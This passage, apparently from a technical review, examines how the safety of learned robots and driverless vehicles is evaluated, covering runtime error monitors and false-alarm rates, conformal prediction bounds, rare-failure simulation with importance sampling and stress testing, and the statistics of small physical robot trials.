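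When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, which the network could not label correctly, this perfect monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in at least half of the tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images. The monitor did worse when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of familiar ones, and it also rejected many correct outputs. At one level of added brightness, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting every brightened image would discard four correct labels for each wrong one.

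Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. They recommend scoring monitors by how well they catch the errors of the model they protect, which takes no extra work when the test data have labels.

Aviation researchers have taken up the same distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation as things to monitor. Checks on input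 and output alone can miss cases where the image looks normal and the output is confident, but the network has not picked up the features it needs.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Even a monitor that scores well on real errors can be unusable if those errors are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 95% of these errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If its scores follow two bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.99. In a million frames:

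| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous error | 100 | 95 |
| No dangerous error | 999,900 | 49,995 |

Only 95 of the 50,090 alarms, about 0.2%, are real. At 10 frames a second, the robot gets about 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds, and three or four real ones. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 frame in 10,500.

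AUROC does not reveal this problem because recall and the false-alarm rate are each calculated within one group of frames, so the relative sizes of the groups do not affect it. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad frames, this monitor's precision would be 95%. Developers therefore need to estimate how often errors occur in operation before they can say how often a monitor will stop the robot.

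### Filtering over time

A common remedy is to act only on persistent alarms, for example by stopping the robot after five in a row. This would cut needless stops from 1,800 an hour to about one every 94 hours if false alarms were independent from frame to frame. But false alarms, like misses, tend to persist. If each false alarm has a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the robot still makes about 56 needless stops an hour.

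Filtering also delays every real alarm by 0.4 seconds. Errors that last fewer than five frames never trigger a stop. If the monitor detects an error in each frame with 95% probability and its misses are independent, an error that lasts exactly five frames has a 77% chance of triggering a stop. Filtering does not help with kinds of error that the monitor cannot recognise at all.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues compared several ways of filtering a monitor's scores in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), using robots that had learned tasks from human demonstrations. A monitor that used only the current step flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up scores over a short window of recent steps greatly reduced these false alarms and delayed warnings only slightly. Adding up scores over the whole run could improve accuracy further, but the warnings came much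 later. Römer and colleagues concluded that this version recognised failed runs mainly because they last longer. Such a monitor does little to protect a person standing beside the robot.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

What a false alarm costs, and what a correct one is worth, depends on how the robot responds. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore score the whole system. The safety return R_S adds up how safe the situation is at each step after a prediction, and the mission return R_M does the same for progress on the task. Averaged over all situations in the operational design domain, the three measures are:

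- Safety gain = R_S(model with monitor) − R_S(model alone)
- Residual hazard = R_S(perfect model) − R_S(model with monitor)
- Availability cost = R_M(model alone) − R_M(model with monitor)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model, so together they show what share of that hazard the monitor removes.

In one experiment, a simulated car drives down a city street and a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. Over 53 runs, the researchers disturbed the camera image with smoke, glare, noise and other faults. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or if detected boxes appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. In another experiment, a drone looks for an emergency landing zone in an aerial image, and a monitor re-examines each candidate zone at higher resolution. The researchers scored each monitor twice:

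| Experiment | What the score is based on | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detection errors without an alarm | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe zones that the monitor accepted | 0.805 | 0.195 | not applicable |
| Drone | Danger of the zone finally chosen | 0.108 | 0.212 | not applicable |

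The car's monitor removes 76% of the hazard with little downside when judged on detection errors, but when judged on what happens to the car and the pedestrian, it prevents half of the collisions and cuts driving time by 80%. The simulation exaggerates the loss of driving time because a stopped car never sets off again, so one false alarm ends the run. It also overstates the safety gain because the car stops instantly. The monitor prevented only about four of eight collisions, too few to estimate the share precisely, and the 95% interval runs from 16% to 84%.

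The drone's result changes for a different reason. A false alarm can itself be dangerous, because if the monitor rejects a good landing zone and there is no other, the drone shuts off its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. When the score includes this danger, the share of hazard removed falls from about 80% to 34%, and for some images the safety gain is negative.

### Conformal prediction

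Conformal prediction offers something that AUROC does not, a guaranteed error rate. It turns any model's prediction into a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability 1 − ε. Suppose a model predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second. Engineers run it on n recorded examples that it has not seen in training, note the error in each, and take the error in position

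⌈(1 − ε)(n + 1)⌉

when they rank the errors from smallest to largest. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, this is the 90th smallest error. If it is 0.4 metres, the robot draws a circle of that radius around every prediction and stays out of it.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. When the error on a new example is ranked with the errors on the 99 old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so the chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest old error is at least 90%. This holds for any model, though a poor one gets large circles. The argument requires exchangeability, which means that every order of the old and new examples is equally likely. A new building or a different crowd breaks this condition, and a robot can break it too if its behaviour changes how people move.

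Strict targets also need a lot of data. The formula gives a finite circle only if n is at least 1/ε − 1, which is 9 examples for a 90% target, 99 for 99% and 9,999 for 99.99%. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With a 90% target and a particular set of 99 examples, the true coverage could easily be anywhere from about 83% to 95%.

Coverage is also an average over situations, which is a more serious limit for safety. Suppose 95% of the predictions are for people walking and 5% are for people kneeling. If the circles contain the true position 94% of the time for walkers and 14% of the time for kneelers, overall coverage is 90% and the guarantee holds. Engineers can calibrate each group separately, but only if they have thought of the group and have enough examples of it.

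Adaptive versions drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the size of the sets during operation, enlarging them after a miss. This suits robots that move through crowds, because they can see a moment later where each person went. But in a *CoCoNav* (2026) experiment under changed conditions, a standard adaptive method repeatedly expanded its uncertainty to infinity, which leaves a robot no safe path. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) trims its sets so that the robot can still move, but acknowledges that trimming removes the guarantee and that coverage can temporarily fall below the 90% target in unfamiliar scenes. The robot in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) fell slightly short of its 99% safety level because the neural network that estimates the safety margin makes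 errors.

### Conformal bounds on physical robots

Thumm and colleagues come closest to the form of a safety claim. Their system predicts the positions of 13 joints at 10 moments and draws a sphere around each predicted position, with a target that no more than 0.01% of actual positions fall outside their spheres. On test recordings, 0.016% did. But a robot needs all 130 spheres to be right, and at least one missed its joint in 1.3% of predictions. Calibrating for the whole prediction at once cut this to 0.05% but made the median sphere 4.6 times as large.

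They replayed the failed predictions at 265 billion random positions around a simulated arm to estimate how often a wrong sphere would endanger a person. In four cases, the arm would have touched the person after the safety check had approved the movement. From this they derived an upper bound of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour with 99.999% confidence, just below the limit of 10⁻⁶ for the performance level that collaborative robots commonly need. They state that the bound is necessary but not sufficient for certification, since the standard also requires a suitable hardware architecture.

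The bound assumes that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes an hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, a worker who spends half of each hour there would face about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, well over the limit. The calibration data were half of one person's recordings, and the test data came from one other person. The 99.999% therefore accounts for chance variation in how that person moved and for overlapping recordings, but not for differences between people. In a later test with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it, but the paper does not give the number of trials.

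Coverage can fall well below its target on real hardware, as it did with the stair-climbing robot. Dong and colleagues calibrated regions to a 90% target on two unfamiliar staircases and tested them on two others. For a model trained and calibrated only on clean demonstrations, the regions contained the true point 49% to 73% of the time, depending on how far ahead it was. Adding artificial laser scans from slightly shifted positions to both the training and calibration data raised coverage to 84% to 92%. An online conformal method reached 86% to 88%, but only because the researchers gave it the true path during the test, which a robot on an unknown staircase would not have.

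The extra scans also helped the robot move more reliably. On the four unfamiliar staircases, people had to intervene eight times when the model was trained without the extra scans and once when it was trained with them. A planner designed to give less weight to uncertain points did not stop the robot from running into obstacles, because the model trained without the extra scans was confident about wrong points.

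Conformal thresholds for failure monitors provide a weaker guarantee. Römer and colleagues set theirs using only successful runs, so the bound limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not the number of failures the monitor misses. In physical tests, the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes passed) was 0.85 for folding a rope and 0.96 for pushing a chair. They calibrated it with ten runs per task at targets from 90% to 99%, but by the formula above, ten runs can support only the 90% target. Across these and three simulated tasks, the best-scoring threshold, which the conformal bound does not cover, caught 91% of failures but stopped 35% of successful runs. A version that the bound covers stopped 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures.

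Changed conditions reduce performance further. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) introduced new objects, clutter and different lighting to test a monitor that uses the internal activations of a vision-language-action model controlling a real arm. Its F1 was 0.41 with conformal thresholds set on runs in familiar conditions. Adding deliberately altered scenes and instructions to its training and calibration data raised F1 to 0.54. An alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because about 58% of the runs failed. That comparison is harsh on the monitor, because its F1 is an average over nine thresholds, some of which rarely trigger an alarm, and F1 gives no credit for letting a successful run continue. With a second model on the same arm, the improved monitor scored 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for an alarm on every run.

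## Simulation and the search for rare failures

Thumm and colleagues based their bound for a robot arm on 265 billion simulated positions, far more than anyone could try with a real arm. Developers of driverless cars use simulation for the same reason, and because a simulated crash hurts nobody. They run simulations either to find failures that engineers can fix or to estimate how often the car will fail in operation. A safety claim needs the estimate, but a search for failures also produces a percentage of runs that ended in a crash, which is easily mistaken for that estimate.

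### Searching for failures

A simulator usually draws its disturbances, such as sensor noise or another driver's lane change, at random from a probability model. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that instead chooses them with reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm improves by trial and reward. The algorithm receives the highest reward when it causes a failure using likely disturbances. Likelihood matters because some disturbance can almost always cause a failure whatever the robot does, such as an oncoming car swerving into its lane at the last moment.

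Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and reported the most likely near-collisions they found to its developers. A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for situations in which only one fails, which is useful for checking a software update against the previous version.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied adaptive stress testing to a commercial planner for driverless trucks. In the simulated scene, a car cuts in front of the truck, and the algorithm adds noise to the truck's estimate of the car's position. Its reward has three parts:

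- log p(a) at each step, where p(a) is the probability density of the noise a
- 0 if the run ends in a collision
- −α − c × d_min if it ends without one, where d_min is the smallest distance between the vehicles and α and c are constants

The penalty for d_min steers the algorithm towards near misses before it has found any collision. Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling. This method trains a generative model on the 30% of noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together, draws new sequences from the model, and repeats.

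| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random sampling | 2,000 | 0% | not comparable |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

Every row used the same truck and scene, so the differences come from the search. When the researchers changed only the learning rate of the stress-testing algorithm, the share of runs with a collision ranged from 3% to 96%. The log-probabilities differ so much that, under the stated noise model, a typical sequence from adaptive stress testing would almost never occur. Only the plain runs give direct evidence of the collision rate. By the rule of three, 2,000 runs without a collision put that rate below 0.15% per run for this scene and noise.

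Counting failures is also misleading because a search can find the same failure many times. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that adaptive stress testing tends to find similar failures repeatedly, and to find crashes that no driver could have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the reward to find more varied and useful failures. In the truck study, 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing fell into three patterns. The diffusion method found nine collisions. Avoiding four of them would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of, and the other five were planner failures.

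The five planner failures the search found are valuable to the engineers who have to fix them, especially since plain sampling had found none. But Lee and colleagues point out that such methods generally cannot prove the absence of failures, even when a search finds none.

Warner and colleagues treat their noise model as a specification and argue that a truck whose sensors meet it should be at least as safe as the simulated truck. This is doubtful if sensor errors persist from frame to frame, as missed detections do, because errors in the model are independent of one another. A real sensor could meet the specification at every step and still place the car a metre too far left for several seconds.

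### Estimating a rate with importance sampling

Plain sampling gives an honest estimate of a failure rate but needs a huge number of runs. If the probability of failure in a run is p, the relative standard error after n runs is

√[(1 − p) / (n p)]

With simple random sampling, estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million simulation runs, which produce only about 100 failures.

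Importance sampling makes failures common and then corrects for having done so. Testers draw each scene x from an altered distribution q(x) instead of the normal one, P(x), and give each failure the weight W(x) = P(x)/q(x). The estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) Σ W(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose the altered scheme makes a tenth of runs fail and every failure has the same weight. That weight must be 10⁻⁶ / 0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The relative error is now √[0.9 / (0.1 n)], which falls to 10% after 900 runs. In a typical set of 900 runs, 90 fail, so the estimated failure probability is 90 × 10⁻⁵ / 900 = 10⁻⁶, or one in a million.

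Constant weights are ideal. If a few failures have much larger weights than the rest, they dominate the sum and the error shrinks more slowly. A good scheme therefore has to produce each kind of failure roughly in proportion to how often it happens in normal operation. A search for failures does not have to do this. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that a search may settle on a single kind of failure, whereas an efficient estimate often requires samples from several.

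### A failure mode that the scheme never samples

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that importance sampling can greatly underestimate a failure rate without any warning in the data. Their example has a single normally distributed disturbance that causes failure at either extreme. Suppose, for instance, that a truck crashes if it perceives a neighbouring car at least 4 standard deviations too far to the left or at least 3 too far to the right. These errors have probabilities of about 3.2 and 135 in 100,000, so the true crash rate is about 138 in 100,000 runs.

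A tester who knows only about the leftward crashes centres the noise at 4 standard deviations to the left, so half the runs crash. After 10,000 runs, the weighted estimate is about 3.2 crashes in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 3.3, but the true rate is over 40 times higher. Each run has about a one in 800 billion chance of producing a rightward crash, so more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

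The estimate is unbiased if q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. This scheme meets that condition, but its estimate from a limited number of runs can still be far from the true value.

Subset simulation, another common method, has a similar weakness. It splits a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. A one-in-a-million crash might be split into six stages, such as passing within 5 metres and then within 3, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the stage before. If all the runs that survive the early stages are heading for the same kind of crash, the later stages will miss other kinds. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods based partly on consultation with practitioners, companies already use subset simulation and similar techniques but find them hard to apply to scenes with many variables.

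Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to mark a region of scenes that contains every failure, then sample that whole region. A poor classifier makes the region too large and the bound too high, which is safer than underestimating the rate. The bound is guaranteed only if larger disturbances never turn a crash into a safe run. This may hold for a delay in braking, but a large enough position error could place the other car outside the truck's lane and change what the planner does.

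Later methods need fewer samples and give less conservative estimates. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a 10% relative error. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a method that adapts a mixture of sampling distributions to follow several failure modes at once, and reports accurate estimates for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000. Those probabilities come from test problems in which failures are much more common than fatal crashes.

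*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Such guarantees do not remove the problem of missed modes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for deriving them, requires a known upper limit on the importance weights. A failure that the scheme almost never samples has a very large weight, so someone who does not know that the failure exists will set the limit too low.

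### The curse of rarity

Rare failures also make it difficult for a neural network to learn the sampling scheme. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the difficulty arises because dangerous events are very rare and depend on a very large number of variables. They consider the shape of the distribution, the familiar "long tail" of unusual events, inessential to the problem.

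A network learns by averaging the directions in which each example in a batch would change its parameters. If one example in a million involves danger, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including one, so nearly every update contains no information about danger. Liu and Feng show that, if ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, discarding them leaves the average direction unchanged and reduces its variance. With a further assumption about the size of the contributions, the variance is multiplied by at most the probability of a dangerous example, so at one in a million it falls by a factor of at least a million.

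The variance grows exponentially when rarity is measured on a logarithmic scale. In terms of the probability p itself, the variance grows as 1/p, as does the number of runs that plain sampling needs.

The problem becomes harder as robots improve, because a safer car produces fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng suggest collecting or generating more data on rare events, building models that generalise better from few examples, and preventing dangerous situations, for example with roadside sensors. Prevention would make cars safer but their failure rates harder to measure.

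### Accelerated tests with trained traffic

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) put the first suggestion into practice in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They built a traffic model from recordings of human driving, in which each surrounding car chooses among 33 manoeuvres every tenth of a second with realistic probabilities. At each moment, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening nearby car will make a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in. All the other cars continue to drive normally, so that the traffic changes as little as possible.

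The training method discards every time step from which a crash could not soon follow and joins the rest together. In tests on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane motorway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps. The network is rewarded for reducing the variance of the weighted estimate, so causing a crash does not in itself increase its reward.

The target precision was a 90% interval extending 30% either side of the estimated crash rate.

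| Test | Plain tests needed | Accelerated tests needed | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In the last two rows, a real car drove on empty test tracks in Michigan among virtual cars from the simulator.

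On the two-lane motorway, the hostile traffic raised the share of tests with a crash from 1.58 in 10 million to 3.2 in 1,000, a factor of about 20,000. The speed-up was only a tenth of that because the weights varied. With constant weights, about 9,300 tests would have been enough.

To check for bias, Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million plain simulations of this road, and the crash rates, types and severities agreed. This is a much better check than most such studies offer. But at the measured rate, 234 million runs contain only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could easily miss a 25% error in the overall crash rate and a larger error in the rate for any single type of crash.

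A test that causes many crashes can still give a misleading crash rate. In an alternative version of the training, the network learned from its own latest tests instead of a fixed testing policy. It caused more and more crashes during training, but its estimate of the crash rate was too low.

The results for the real car are harder to trust because nobody can run 25 million ordinary tests to check them. The method also makes crashes more frequent only when they begin with another car's hostile manoeuvre. The tested car's own failures, such as braking for no reason or losing track of its position, remain about as rare as in normal traffic, so 117 tests would almost certainly include none.

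In this study, "unbiased" means that the accelerated tests have the same expected result as plain tests in the same traffic model, not that they match real roads. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly vary moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenes. The other four include weather and road rules. Converted to miles, the simulated two-lane crash rate is about 0.6 per million, a third of the 1.9 per million that they give for US drivers, but this difference does not show that the simulated car is three times safer than a person.

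Models of surrounding traffic are also uncertain about the behaviour that precedes crashes, which matters most here. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that driving recordings often contain only typical behaviour. A model fitted to them has to extrapolate to pre-crash behaviour. Importance sampling then estimates the consequences of that extrapolation very precisely, even if the extrapolation is wrong.

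### Measuring agreement between simulation and reality

Engineers test how far they can trust a simulator by running the same trials in simulation and in the real world, then usually measuring the correlation between the paired scores. As with detection scores and collisions, a high correlation supports only a ranking, in this case of conditions by difficulty. The correlation can be high even if every simulated success rate is 20 percentage points too high.

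Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of paired trials to correct many simulated ones. Their estimate of the real average score is

average simulated score in all trials + average of (real − simulated) in the paired trials

Suppose a simulated robot arm scores 0.80 on average across 760 objects. Testers choose 60 of these objects at random and try them on the real arm. On these 60, the real arm scores 0.70 and the simulated arm scores 0.78, a difference of 0.08. The corrected estimate for the real arm across all 760 objects is therefore 0.80 − 0.08 = 0.72.

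Because testers choose the pairs of real and simulated scores at random, the average difference is an unbiased estimate of the simulator's error, however large that error is. Badithela and colleagues then compute a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, even with a poor simulator, although a poor simulator makes the interval wider. Simulation helps only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores do. If both sets of scores are equally spread out, the correlation between them must be above 0.5.

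The experiments tested the method on a real arm that picked up and placed toy kitchen items. One control model was trained on 200 demonstrations with a toy tomato. The other, π0, was a general-purpose robot model further trained on seven objects. Each experiment used 60 paired trials.

| Control model | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato model | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
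| π0, three starting positions | about −0.05 | none |

For the tomato model, 700 extra simulations reduced the width of the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. More simulations can narrow the interval only to a minimum width set by the 60 real trials. In an experiment with π0 that went up to 50,000 simulations, the interval had almost reached its minimum width by 5,000.

The last two rows of the table use the same arm, model and simulator, but one leaves out the hardest starting position. Without that position, the simulator could no longer predict which trials would go well. A correlation therefore depends on the conditions tested, and a wide range of difficulty can inflate it, just as a wide range of detector quality can.

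The interval is also valid only if the paired and extra objects come from the same population. In these experiments, the real objects came from a collection of about 120, and the extra simulated ones came from a separate library that the researchers filtered to resemble the real ones. They acknowledge that this is an approximation, because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models exists.

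Savings of 20% to 25% are useful for measuring success rates, but the method cannot reliably estimate a real injury rate from a simulated one. Its correction estimates rare harm no more precisely than the real trials do. If nobody is hurt in 60 paired trials, real or simulated, every difference is zero, yet the real injury rate could still be as high as 5% per trial.

Engineers can check how well a simulator predicts rare harm only indirectly, through more common events. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) scores each run by the shortest time to collision and estimates how often it falls below a threshold. Times below two seconds are common enough to compare with real traffic. If the simulator gets their frequency wrong, its crash rate deserves little trust. Even an accurate frequency wouldn't validate the crash rate, because a simulator could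 model following distances well but last-moment swerves badly.

### Scenario coverage and pass rates

Developers often report simulation results as the number of scenarios tested and the share the robot passed. These numbers don't give a failure rate unless they are combined with how often each scenario occurs in operation. An international standard, ISO 34502 (2022), sets out a framework for evaluating driving systems with scenarios.

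An invented test of a warehouse vehicle shows the difference:

| Scenario | Tests | Passed | Encounters per 1,000 hours | Expected failures per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person crosses in full view | 800 | 800 | 5,000 | 0 (upper bound 19) |
| Person steps out from behind a rack | 150 | 147 | 200 | 4 |
| Person kneels in the aisle | 50 | 40 | 1 | 0.2 |

The pass rate is 98.7%. The row for kneeling workers, where a fifth of the tests failed, adds little to the expected number of failures because workers rarely kneel in the aisle. The row with no failures contributes the most uncertainty, because 800 passes are consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.4%, which could mean 19 failures in 1,000 hours at 5,000 encounters. The developer could raise the pass rate to 99.35% without changing the vehicle by adding another thousand tests of people crossing in full view.

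Scenario counts are easy to inflate. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios in which only 4 were distinct. The rest repeated those 4 with changes to objects that did not affect how the vehicle should drive. The paper also criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the rates reflect real outcomes.

Coverage, the share of possible scenarios that the tests include, depends on which scenarios the developer counts as possible. Ten variables with ten values each give ten billion combinations, so developers usually test each value, or each pair of values, at least once. Testing every pair can still miss a crash that happens only when low sun, a wet floor and a reflective jacket occur together. A developer can reach 100% coverage by leaving difficult variables off the list.

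The pass criterion needs the same scrutiny. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck approaching from behind. A test that only checks traffic rules would fail this car even though it avoided a crash. Checking only for collisions would avoid that mistake, but it would also pass a car that ran the light for no reason.

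Operating records can show roughly how much a scenario catalogue leaves out. If 50 kinds of scenario each appear once in a log of 10,000 encounters, the standard Good-Turing estimate is that about 0.5% of future encounters will be of a kind not yet in the log. At the warehouse's rate of 5,201 encounters per 1,000 hours, that is about 26 unfamiliar encounters every 1,000 hours, several times the number of failures the scenario tests predict. The estimate assumes that future encounters resemble past ones, so a robot that moves to a new site needs a new log.

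## Trials on physical robots

Trials on a real robot do not depend on a simulator's accuracy, but they are slow, and people have to reset the scene after each attempt and repair whatever breaks. Most researchers therefore run very few. Abuelsamen (2026) surveyed 113 papers on robot hands with learned control in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*. Of the 89 that report experiments on a real robot, 19 do not give the number of trials. Among the papers that give a count per task or condition, the most common number is 10 and the median is 15.

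Researchers usually report the task success rate, the share of attempts that meet their criterion for success. These criteria differ widely. In one paper, a grasp is successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, while another requires half a second in simulation.

### How much a small trial can show

If a robot succeeds in all 20 of its trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate still starts at 83.2% (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, *Physical AI*, 2026). The 14% failure rate given earlier for the same record comes from a one-sided bound, which puts the whole 5% chance of error at one end. Abuelsamen calculates that measuring a success rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 trials. With 10 trials, the margin is about 30 points (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, *RoboLab*, 2026).

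Developers often want to know whether a new policy (the model that chooses the robot's movements) is better than the old one. If the true success rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of trials needed with each policy is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

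| True rates | Trials per policy |
|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 97 |
| 60% and 70% | 356 |
| 68% and 76% | about 490 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Gao and colleagues give the figure of 356. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) reports the 68% and 76%, which are the success rates of two general-purpose policies at putting a carrot on a plate. It estimates that 200 trials per policy would have about an even chance of detecting such a difference, and that an 80% chance would take about 500. The last row is the most relevant to safety. A developer needs thousands of trials to show that an update halved the rate of a dangerous event from 2% of attempts to 1%.

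Published comparisons often fall short of these numbers. Gao and colleagues describe tests of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, in which storing the model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 lowered real-robot success from 71.3% to 58.1%. The developers say the conversion slowed the model down, which changed how the robot behaved. This explanation is plausible and suggests that a trial result depends on the robot's computer as well as its policy. But with 80 trials per version, the 13-point gap is slightly too small to rule out chance by the usual 5% standard.

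### Stopping early and scoring partial progress

Testers can save trials by stopping as soon as the answer is clear. They cannot do this with an ordinary significance test, because checking after every trial and stopping at the first significant result pushes the rate of false findings well above 5%. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe a sequential test that avoids this problem. The tester runs the policies in pairs of trials and keeps a running total X, which starts at 1. After each pair, the tester updates it:

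X → X × [1 + ξ (r_new − r_old)]

Here r_new and r_old are the two policies' scores, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that may depend only on earlier trials. The tester declares the new policy better when X reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the tester checks.

With ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies X by 1.5, so eight such pairs in a row are enough. A pair in which both policies fail leaves X unchanged if trials are scored only as success or failure. With graded scores, such a pair can still change X. For example, X rises by a third if the new policy completes five of six steps and the old one completes one.

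Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to the records of an earlier study, which had compared two ways of training a policy on five simulated and five real tasks:

| | Trials in the original plan | Sequential test, success or failure only | Sequential test, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Real robot | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Using graded scores reduced the number of trials by 70% in simulation and about 45% on real robots. These percentages depend on the original plan of 50 real trials per policy and task, which the paper calls arbitrary. They also depend on how much the policies differ in performance, and the comparison on one of the five real tasks was still undecided after all 50 trials.

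A graded test compares average progress rather than success rates, so it can rank a policy that never succeeds above one that sometimes does. A policy that always stops halfway averages 0.5, while one that completes 40% of its attempts and does nothing in the rest averages 0.4. Neither score measures harm. Testers could use the same test to compare peak contact forces, since it works with any score that has fixed limits, but it compares averages, which a rare violent contact barely changes.

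### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials. Suppose a tester places a cup in four positions and runs five attempts at each. If the position largely determines the outcome, 20 successes are much weaker evidence than they appear. With n trials in groups of m, and a correlation ρ between outcomes in the same group, the effective number of trials is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

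For ρ = 0.5, the 20 trials provide about as much information as seven independent trials. For ρ = 1, they provide only as much as four, and the lower bound on the success rate drops from 83% to 40%. Testing on new objects has the same problem, because five attempts with one mug provide little information about other mugs. Abuelsamen found that 40 of the 113 papers report how many unseen objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer. He calculated that estimating the success rate for unseen objects to within 10 percentage points requires 93 objects.

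Repeated trials of a mobile robot in the same place may not be independent. In the stair-climbing experiment by Dong and colleagues, people intervened eight times with one model and once with another. If the nine interventions were independent, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. But the robot climbed only four staircases, and one awkward landing could account for several interventions. The count also depends on how cautious the person walking beside the robot is.

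Comparing two policies can take fewer trials if both face the same starting conditions, because their outcomes may then be correlated. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference takes 57 matched pairs, whereas the formula for unmatched trials gives 97 per policy for rates of 40% and 60%. The figure of 57 assumes that the policies' outcomes differ in 30% of pairs, which he acknowledges is a guess because the literature does not report it. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) recommends matching the starting conditions and alternating the policies within a session, so that a worn gripper or fading daylight affects both. It also recommends using a scorer who does not know which policy is running.

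### Changed cameras, objects and instructions

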